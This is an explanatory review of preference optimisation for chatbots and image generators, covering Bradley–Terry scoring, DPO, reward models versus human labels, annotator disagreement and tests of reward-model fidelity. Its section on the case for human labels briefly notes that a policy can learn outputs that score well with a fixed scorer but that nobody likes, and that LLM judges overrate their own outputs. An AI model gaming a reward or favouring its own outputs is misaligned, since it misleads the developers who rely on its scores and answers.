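# Reward Models or Human Labels for Preference Optimisation: How Faithful the Automated Signal Is and When It Wins

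## How human comparisons become a training signal

Preference optimisation is a late stage of training that adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to produce more of what people like. Earlier in training, a language model learns to predict text and an image model learns to recover pictures from noise, but neither learns which of two passable outputs a person would prefer. Nobody has found a formula for that preference, so developers collect comparisons in which a judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use a large number of these choices to tune the model.

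People used to judge which of two outputs was better, but now a program often does. Some teams use a reward model, a network trained on earlier human choices to score an output as people would. Others use an LLM judge, a general language or vision-language model prompted to compare outputs. These labels are cheap, and they may also be good. In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) report beating earlier methods with a third as many images as the best-known human dataset contains. Evaluating that claim requires some knowledge of how a choice between two outputs changes a model's weights.

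### The preference pair

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two outputs, and a label for the one the judge preferred. In *Lecture 2* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the annotator picks it over another that only mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". For image models, the two outputs are pictures made from the same prompt. Much of the image research uses the Pick-a-Pic dataset. *ToPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image models, counts 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts in the dataset's second version after dropping ties, which make up about 12% of the comparisons.

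Annotators are asked to compare outputs instead of scoring each one separately, partly because scores drift. Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by Archit Sharma, describes absolute scores as noisy and poorly calibrated across raters, prompts and even days. Most people also find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to rate one out of ten, and they can recognise a better answer even when they could not write one.

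As Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, a preference label means only that the chosen output is better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The label also usually omits how strong the preference was. Anthropic's early annotators marked their choices on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to a binary choice for training. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep the strength of the preference by adding a margin to the training loss, which called for a wider gap in scores when the preference was stronger. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the margin when the gains shrank at scale.

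### From choices to scores

To learn from these choices, a developer needs a rule that connects them to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a positive strength and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the score can be any number at all, which suits a neural network:

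P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression in the difference alone:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 1/1.449 ≈ 0.69. The model therefore predicts that 69% of choices will go to A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a reward score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

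A reward model puts this rule to work. Developers usually take a language model that can already follow instructions and add one layer that outputs a single number. They show it a prompt x with the preferred output W and the rejected output L, and they minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L))

With the scores above, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator chose A. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would be 1.17, and the correction to the score gap would be more than twice as large. If a hundred people judged this pair and 69 chose A, the gap with the lowest average loss would be log(69/31), or 0.8, the same gap as above. So in principle, minimising the loss fits the share of people who choose each output, not just which output wins. In practice, few pairs get a hundred labels, so the network has to estimate the split from similar pairs.

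The Bradley–Terry rule also assumes that each output has a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as sometimes happens with real preferences. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that preferences shift with the framing of the question, and that the score must combine helpfulness, tone, length and taste in one number. A 69% preference for A could mean that most people lean mildly towards A or that two camps disagree firmly. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature," and it has remained in use because it worked in early RLHF.

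### From scores to a tuned model

The model that developers are tuning goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In the classic RLHF recipe the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The target is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage (the reference), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reference's. The number β sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the policy could wander off to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores stop being reliable. It could also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

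This recipe works, but it is fiddly. It keeps several large models running at once, and the training is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of it. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the target above has a known best solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference's probability for an output y and multiply it up or down according to the reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt add to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the equation also runs backwards:

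r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both outputs in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. The awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(W | x)/π₀(W | x)] − β log[π(L | x)/π₀(L | x)] )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred output is under the policy being tuned than under the reference, and the second does the same for the rejected output. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Training then raises the probability of W relative to L, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the language model could degenerate.

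β is the term that newcomers tend to find slippery, and the earlier example helps. To express a reward gap of 0.8 with β at 1, the policy must raise the odds of W against L by a factor of 2.2 over the reference. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 3,000. That sounds drastic, though over a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments a language model works in) it comes to about 4% a token. A small β lets the policy move a long way from where it began.

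In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the paper came out in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that people did not find data and settings that worked for DPO until about that autumn.

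An image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and the probability it gives to a finished picture is infeasible to compute. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation of DPO by Wallace and colleagues that Karthik and colleagues build on, therefore uses denoising error in place of likelihood. The training program adds noise to both pictures in a pair at a random step, measures how well the policy and the frozen reference each predict that noise, and adjusts the policy so that its error, relative to the reference's, falls on the preferred picture and rises on the other.

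### Three routes from people to policy

The most direct way to use human comparisons is to train the policy on them with DPO, which assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model but needs no separate reward model. The drawback is that the pairs are fixed. Ideally they would compare outputs from the model being tuned, but most teams reuse a public dataset whose outputs came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest partly correcting this mismatch by first training the reference model on the preferred outputs.

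A second route is to train a reward model on pairs of outputs that people have compared, then use it to score new outputs during reinforcement learning. This extends the human labels to responses that no annotator saw. Some image researchers also pass the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. More simply, a developer can use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N sampled outputs (best-of-N), or fine-tune the policy on those winners.

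The remaining route is to label new pairs with a model and train on them with DPO. The developer generates several outputs for each prompt, scores them, and treats a higher-scoring output as preferred over a lower-scoring one. Karthik and colleagues built their Syn-Pic dataset this way, using a panel of five scorers. An LLM judge can replace the scorers. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that researchers using early versions gave the judge two responses marked A and B and checked which letter it assigned the higher probability, while newer judges write out their reasoning before they choose.

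### What "no human annotation" means

Karthik and colleagues write that their data collection involves no manual annotation. This is true of the new labels, but they still depend indirectly on human judgements through the training of the scorers. The panel includes PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic, and ImageReward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageReward was trained on human ratings of images. The prompts also came from Pick-a-Pic.

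LLM judges also derive from human judgments, but less directly and in ways that are harder to trace. Rafailov and colleagues describe the early ones as language models, already tuned with human feedback, that people then gave a written rubric. Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that made AI labels well known, relied on principles written by people. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that its reward model used harmlessness labels from a language model and helpfulness labels from humans. Even a judge with no preference tuning would still have learned from the human text in its pretraining data what people praise and complain about.

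So the phrase means no *new* annotation. Karthik and colleagues compare a cost of about $50,000 for Pick-a-Pic v2 with about $200 for model-labelled data on a similar scale, but the lower figure relies on reusing human judgements that other people had already paid for. A reward model can label pictures from a generator released yesterday, but it was trained on people's judgements of older pictures.

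In some domains, a program can supply the label by checking the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or testing whether a response is all in lower case. Neither a person nor a model then has to judge quality. Lambert reports that preference pairs labelled this way can beat quality-judged pairs within their narrow domains, but no such check exists for whether a poem is good.

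### Fidelity and usefulness

Arguments about reward models and human labels tend to conflate fidelity, which is how closely the reward model's judgements match those of the people it stands for, with usefulness, which is whether training on its labels yields a policy whose outputs people prefer. Fidelity does not determine usefulness. Developers train a reward model for accuracy in classifying pairs, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy," and the loss does not measure the quality of the resulting policy.

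Two judges can agree with human labels equally often and still train different policies. In the earlier example, 69% of people choose A. A judge that copies human labels but flips one in five at random would choose A about 61% of the time, shrinking the learned score gap from 0.8 to roughly 0.46. A would still score higher, so given enough pairs, a policy trained on these labels would move in the right direction, though with a weaker signal. A second judge might also depart from the human label one time in five, but always in favour of the longer response. Its labels would train the policy to pad its responses, but a fidelity test that reports only the agreement rate would not reveal this, because both judges agree with people 80% of the time.

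In real systems too, how well a model scores as a reward model is only loosely related to how useful it is to developers. Lambert observes that LLM judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, yet developers use them widely in training. A DPO-tuned policy contains an implicit reward model, and Zhong and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally produce poorer reward models than explicit ones, even though the policy is what the developer wanted.

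Usefulness is the harder of the two to measure, because the surest way is to ask people, which brings back the expense the proxy was meant to remove. Image researchers often use reward models for this step as well. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 in several ways and counted how often each version beat the original on the dataset's test prompts. Under PickScore, Diffusion-DPO won 80.4% of the time and plain supervised fine-tuning won 80.0%, nearly a tie. Under HPSv2, another scorer trained on human choices, fine-tuning won 84.2% of the time and Diffusion-DPO won 72.0%. No person judged the pictures, so these results don't show which scorer was right. A claim about usefulness needs an evaluator, human or automated, that had no part in labelling or rewarding the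 training data. Human panels are often small. The one in *ToPO* had 16 participants, who compared pictures from 300 prompts without knowing which method had made them.

### The case for each source

Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Speed may be an even stronger reason to use model labels. A smaller contract for human data, at around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and Lambert warns that teams should expect to discard much of the early ones. Vendors book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. The policy keeps changing in the meantime, and preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the outputs come from the model now in training or a closely related one. A reward model can label new outputs the same day. Human datasets also become outdated. Karthik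 and colleagues point out that Pick-a-Pic's images are 512 pixels a side, while most recent generators produce images at 1,024.

The case for human labels is that automated labellers make the same mistakes consistently. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. More data averages out noise but not bias. LLM judges, for example, tend to rate their own outputs too highly. A single score per output also hides how much people disagreed, and a policy trained long enough against a fixed scorer can learn to produce outputs that score well but that nobody likes. Human labellers have biases too, such as favouring long answers and flattery, but a reward model trained on their labels can inherit those biases and add its own. The leading labs seem to agree with this case at least partly. Academic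 studies find model labels about as good as human ones, but Lambert reports that the labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive moat. He acknowledges that the advantage may come more from the prompts and from what users reveal through ordinary use than from the labels.

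## What human preference labels record and where annotators disagree

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with people, but people often disagree with each other. To test a reward model that outputs a spread of scores, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement in two public datasets where several annotators judged each item. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 4, and their helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43.5% of responses. Even correctness ratings differed that much for 42.0%. In MultiPref, annotators compare two responses on a five-step scale, and they favoured opposite responses overall in 45.6% of pairs.

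These figures overstate disagreement, because a single stray rating can widen the range. If five people independently rate a response that deserves a 3, and each has a 20% chance of giving it a 2 and a 20% chance of giving it a 4, there is a 42% chance that their ratings include both a 2 and a 4, even though nobody misses by more than a point. Such small errors would rarely leave a gap in the middle, though. In this example, the chance of a mix of 2s and 4s with no 3s is only about 1%. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters of ratings for 28.2% of responses on helpfulness, and both low and high ratings for 24.3%. Larger errors could explain some of these, but many probably reflect real differences of judgement.

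Annotators also disagree far more about some questions than others. They were unanimous on harmlessness for 87.1% of MultiPref's items. Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreement on the other questions comes from their subjectivity, not from the task format. That seems right, but agreement on harmlessness may also be high because ordinary prompts often produce two harmless responses, which everyone can mark as a tie.

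### Four reasons for disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, the only kind a model can learn. Someone choosing between human labels and a reward model also needs to know which disagreements the reward model should learn.

Some disagreements are mistakes, such as when an annotator skims a long answer or clicks the wrong button. If these mistakes are random, a reward model trained on enough pairs will average them out to some extent, as a proxy should.

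Inattention is harder to remove when it affects some pairs more than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden". In a close pair, the two responses are about equally good. In a hidden one, the difference is large but takes effort to see, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Annotators may split evenly in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model then infers a small gap in score for both. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

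η + βΔ

where Δ is the real difference in value, β is the attention the annotator gives to it, and η is a default lean, for instance towards the response shown first. With no lean, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²), so halving the attention quadruples the labels. If the lean is unknown, no number of labels is enough.

Uneven attention can put the wrong response first even when most annotators choose correctly on every pair. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three responses and C is the worst. About 60% of annotators choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, because they pay more attention to that last pair. When each pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by total wins. With 100 votes per pair, A gets 120 wins and B gets 128, so B ranks first. Xing also found cycles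 too large to be sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but differing tastes could too.

Annotators also disagree when their instructions are unclear. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Their averaged labels measure neither quality, and a proxy trained on them will learn an unintended mix of the two. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions so that the intended meaning is clear.

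In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much discretion vague instructions leave annotators. They took pairs of responses from two safety datasets and asked GPT-4o which response better fitted each of 21 principles. Where at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, human annotators had still chosen the other response in 28.9% of pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The annotators were not working from these 21 principles, so the figures don't show that they broke any rules. The figures also depend on GPT-4o's reading of each principle. When GPT-4o was itself tested as an annotator, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but it was being compared with its own judgments of what the principles favoured. Two reward models fine-tuned on the HH-RLHF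 labels went against the principles in about 22% of cases, less often than the annotators whose choices they had learned from, and this may be because some of the annotators' mistakes averaged out.

Annotators also disagree because their values and tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a close reading of 100 contested examples from each of two datasets, one of them HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about how to format an answer, about requests where the choice came down to personal taste, and about whether a chatbot should have refused or which of two refusals was better. Careful annotators with clear instructions would still disagree in these ways. If the aim is to learn what people want, a proxy should reproduce this disagreement, predicting a 60–40 split where people divide 60–40.

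The remaining possibility is that the annotator had no settled preference and answered because the task required an answer.

### When a label is evidence of a preference

RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth when annotators differ. Many researchers have questioned the last assumption, arguing that disagreement can reflect legitimate differences in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the first two in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

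In a 1964 study of opinion surveys, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Later experiments showed that people often form preferences on the spot. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of 10% mortality, though the two figures mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label is good evidence of a preference only if the annotator would give it again later, after a change of wording, or with the two responses in the opposite order. If an annotator picks A over B on 75% of occasions, they accept this as a weak preference that is defensible to train on. But if the annotator has no view at all, the answer carries no information about values, and they would exclude or downweight it. A proxy should not imitate such answers. Consistency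 tests also can't detect a stable misreading, such as when an annotator always reads "helpful" as "comforting".

The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for how often it applies is weaker and comes from two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale, and one person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Across the dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators gave scores at least 15 points apart to 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicate items (19.9%). However, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the annotator may have been scoring different answers to the same prompt, which can deserve different scores.

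A robustness check at the same similarity threshold adds to the doubt. It includes 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. That rate is nearly the same for loosely similar and identical prompts, as we would expect if the inconsistency mostly reflected differences between the responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 exact repeats by hand, attributing 25 to non-attitudes, where the annotator had no preference, and 14 to preferences the annotator had made up on the spot. They classified every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude because they could think of no reason to prefer one such exchange to another. They acknowledge that the sorting was interpretive. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so their counts don't show how common non-attitudes are.

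In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two questions about executives' degrees and 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one annotator scored 100 and 0. This is better evidence than the PRISM figures, but it covers only three pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

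Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The filter removed the less consistent half of the annotators. In an appendix, they count 17 prompts whose verdict changed, which would be 18.6% of only about 91 prompts, and 11 whose verdict changed when the less consistent half voted instead. These verdicts came from simulated panels of five. Some verdicts on borderline prompts would probably change whichever half voted, and they did not compare their result with a random half.

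They also found that the less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and they infer that the inconsistency is a bias towards leniency and not just noise. But they measure inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary within a theme such as privacy, relative to random sets of prompts. A person's scores would also vary if they carefully separated mild requests from serious ones within a theme.

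Perhaps the biggest limitation is that both datasets contain scores, while most preference optimisation uses comparisons. Someone whose score for a friendly greeting varies between 10 and 100 might still choose it over a rude one every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences. They also leave open whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

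Their practical advice is more reliable than their percentages. One answer isn't enough to distinguish a firm preference from a random choice, but repeating some of the questions is cheap. They calculate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at 50 cents per label would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with 20 or more other items between a question and its repeat so that people don't simply remember their answers. A developer who plans to replace annotators with a model could use the results to see which questions people answer consistently enough for a model to learn.

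### Whose judgement the label stands for

Whether a disagreement counts as an error also depends on why the developer asked people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles annotators can play, and the consequences of replacing them depend on the role.

Annotators may serve only to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to label. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their work on InstructGPT, an early model tuned with human feedback, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". One of their screening tests counted against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, disagreement is noise, the designers may overrule any label they dislike, and the annotators need not represent the public. Replacing the annotators with a model is fairly easy to justify, because the designers can label a sample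 themselves and check whether the model matches them better than the annotators do.

Annotators may instead supply evidence. For a question of fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, the developer should look for expertise, and a model can replace the annotators if it is more accurate. To learn what a community finds offensive, the developer needs a representative pool of annotators and should keep the percentages, because the aim is to measure how opinion divides. High agreement then doesn't indicate quality. A model that stands in for these annotators has to reproduce the spread of opinion, which a developer can verify only against a representative sample of people. Coyne classes Anthropic's early RLHF work as using annotators for evidence, since the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement.

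In the remaining role, authority, labels count because of who gave them. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by them, like a "mini-legislature". A model that predicted every one of their votes would still be no substitute for them, so its accuracy would not give it their authority, just as an accurate poll cannot replace an election. A model might still apply rules that such a group had chosen. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group picks the principles and a language model applies them, which Coyne describes as extending the group's judgement.

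Developers rarely say which role they want annotators to play. OpenAI's instructions asked annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that annotators could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne also warns that a company might select annotators who agree with its staff, then present their labels as the public's verdict and so appear to shift responsibility onto the annotators. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. A developer might then have a model judge factual accuracy and still ask people what is offensive.

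### What large collections leave out

Most large preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a pair that divides people 60–40 looks the same as one on which everyone agrees. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) found very few public datasets with several labels per item for their study of disagreement, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, so they used HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The INFINITY-CHAT study, with its 25 annotators, is a rare exception.

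Even when several labels exist, developers often discard the disagreement between them. Huang and colleagues note that standard methods treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on that release would learn from data that overstate how much annotators agreed.

Annotators are also seldom representative of the public, which Coyne attributes to the high cost of annotation and the field's reliance on crowdworkers. This is a serious problem if the labels are meant to show what a community thinks, but a minor one if they are meant to apply the designers' judgement to more cases.

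Other defects are in the outputs that people compare. People's choices between Pick-a-Pic's older, smaller pictures may be sound, but they concern flaws that a newer generator may no longer have, and provide little information about its current flaws.

Some pairs contain two poor outputs. Because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the gap between their scores, a choice between two bad pictures trains the model as strongly as a choice between two good ones. If both pictures show mangled hands, the label provides no information about hands. As generators improve, more of the pairs in an old dataset consist of two outputs that are poor by current standards.

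### Weighting annotators and learning from ordinary users

A developer with several labels per pair can try to work out which annotators to trust. RGPO, a method from Huang and colleagues, starts with a guess at the right label for each pair. It then estimates how often each annotator gives that label and revises the guesses, giving more weight to the reliable annotators, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. RGPO drops pairs that come out as ties and gives contested pairs less weight in the DPO loss. The weighting is mild. With equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote 0.51.

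The relabelling has more effect. It raised the share of ties on MultiPref from 12.3% under a simple vote to 29.0%. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the remaining pairs and scored it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. Plain DPO won 43.7% of the time and RGPO 46.6%. RGPO's win rate fell to 42.5% without the reliability estimates and to 45.4% without the weighting.

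With a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO did slightly worse than plain DPO on the same test. On HelpSteer2, training on the contested labels with plain DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 36.9% to 35.0%, while RGPO brought it back to 36.7%.

RGPO assumes that every pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that there is a single correct answer. Even so, RGPO will score an annotator with unusual but sincere tastes as unreliable, because that person will often disagree with the majority. This is acceptable when annotators are extending the designers' judgement or reporting facts, but it hinders a developer who wants to know how opinion in a population is divided.

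Ordinary users could supply far more labels than paid annotators. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks the user to pick one. Users know best what they wanted from their question, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully, and the company can't check them by asking the same question twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. People who read the responses should pick the stronger model more often than not, while people who click at random will pick it half the time. If μ is the rate at which a fully attentive user picks the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, that user picks it with probability

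½ + η(μ − ½)

If an attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time (μ = 0.74), a user who pays attention half the time and otherwise chooses at random would choose it 62% of the time. The developer can therefore estimate each user's attentiveness from their choices and drop the labels of the least attentive.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, using a reward model to simulate an attentive person. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the tuned model's win rate over its starting point by one to six percentage points across four settings. Filtering did not help when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows only that the method works if people behave as the formula assumes. The experiments also assume that all attentive users favour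 the stronger model at the same rate. If a careful reader prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, the filter will treat that person as inattentive and discard a real preference.

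## Testing how well a reward model agrees with people

A reward model that matches human labels on 68% of pairs is making a lot of mistakes if people almost always agree about those pairs, but if most of the pairs divide opinion, no model could do much better. A developer therefore has to measure how well people agree with each other before judging the model. Most public preference datasets can't be used to measure this because they have only one label per pair.

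### Building a test set

The test pairs should come from the intended use. If the reward model will label pictures from a new generator, the developer should take prompts from real users, make the pictures with that generator, and pair them as the labelling program will. Public benchmarks are a weak substitute. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained two small reward models that scored about the same on a benchmark of image-and-text tasks but differed by 6.4 percentage points at judging hallucinations. When the team used reward models to choose among 16 sampled responses, models that ranked higher on the benchmark did not reliably choose better responses.

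Several people from the group whose judgement the reward model represents should then label each pair independently. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model could stand in for an annotator, though tasks with only two possible answers needed more. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 a label, 100 pairs with three labels each would cost between $300 and $3,000. But 100 pairs give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the true figure is 70%, the estimate could easily be off by nine points, compared with three points for 1,000 pairs.

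With the labels in hand, the developer can work out how well a perfect proxy would do. Suppose 70% of people prefer A in every pair. Two people chosen at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, a proxy that always picks the majority choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time. This is the agreement ceiling, because no proxy can do better against individual labels. Two random people agree 58% of the time, 12 points less, so the proxy's developer could truthfully report that it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. But the proxy never predicts what the other 30% would choose.

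Real pairs are not all equally contested, which makes the ceiling harder to find. If a is the rate at which two people agree, the ceiling lies somewhere between a and

[1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

When two people agree on 58% of pairs (a = 0.58), a perfect proxy matches one person's label between 58% and 70% of the time. The rate is 70% if people split 70–30 on every pair, and 58% if they are unanimous on 16% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, where even a perfect proxy does no better than chance. Collecting several labels per pair narrows the range by showing which pairs are contested.

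Skipping this and averaging the majority's share of the votes in each pair would overstate agreement. With three labels per pair, at least two always match, so even annotators who flipped coins would produce an average majority of 75%.

The last step is to score the proxy against the same labels. The score depends on whether the target is one person's choice or the majority's. If opinion splits 70–30 on every pair, a perfect proxy, which always picks the more popular output, would match an individual's choice on 70% of pairs and the majority of a three-person panel on 78%.

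Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, reported a figure of the second kind. They labelled training pairs with a reward model and had three people check a sample of 30. The model agreed with the human majority 71.4% of the time. No whole number of pairs out of 30 gives 71.4%, so the figure must come from at most 28 pairs, and with 28 the true rate could be from about 53% to 85%. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show whether the model's agreement with people is near the ceiling or barely above chance.

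### What accuracy, calibration and rank correlation leave out

Most developers report accuracy, the share of test examples in which the proxy scores the preferred output above every rejected one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls this the primary metric for reward models and says one reason for its popularity is that it requires only preference labels, not the true value of each output. The paper argues that accuracy is too coarse because it treats every error as harmful, even though different errors affect training in different ways. Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps. This matters little if the proxy only labels pairs for DPO, but reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves.

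Calibration concerns those gaps. The proxy is calibrated if, among all the pairs where its score gap implies a 69% chance of choosing A, people do choose A about 69% of the time. One common measure that rewards calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. In the 70–30 example, a proxy that is certain of the majority choice scores 0.30, while one that gives it a 70% chance scores

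0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Both have an accuracy of 70%, but only the second records that people disagree.

A calibrated proxy can still be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose that on every pair it predicts a 70% chance that people prefer the output it scores higher. If everyone prefers that output on half the pairs, but only 40% of people do on the other half, the average is 70% and the proxy looks calibrated. A proxy that predicts 50% for every pair is also calibrated if the outputs appear in random order, but it is useless for choosing between them.

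Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, such as how people and the proxy rank 20 chatbots. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. They suit a developer who wants to know which chatbot is better overall. They are less useful for checking training labels, because a proxy can misjudge many individual pairs and still rank the chatbots correctly once those errors average out.

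### Standing in for an annotator

None of these measures has a pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that does, called the Alt-Test. At least three annotators label the same items, and the researcher sets one annotator aside. For each item, the researcher checks whether the model or the excluded annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, running a statistical test each time with an allowance in the model's favour because its labels are cheaper. The allowance is 0.1 against crowdworkers and 0.2 against experts. The model passes overall if it passes the statistical test against at least half the annotators.

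For example, three people choose A, A and B, and the model chooses A. If the researcher sets aside the person who chose B, the other two agree with the model, so the model wins. If the researcher sets aside someone who chose A instead, the other two are split, and the model ties. A model that always picks the majority choice never loses, and Calderon and colleagues prove that it is the best possible judge by their measure. That model is also the proxy from the 70–30 example, so the Alt-Test cannot detect that a proxy ignores a minority.

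Six language models from 2024 were tested on ten datasets, and all but one of the datasets had at least one model that passed. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, a task closer to preference labelling than those in the other nine. The MT-Bench experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority on 68% of items, but in the main experiment it did not beat any of the three experts.

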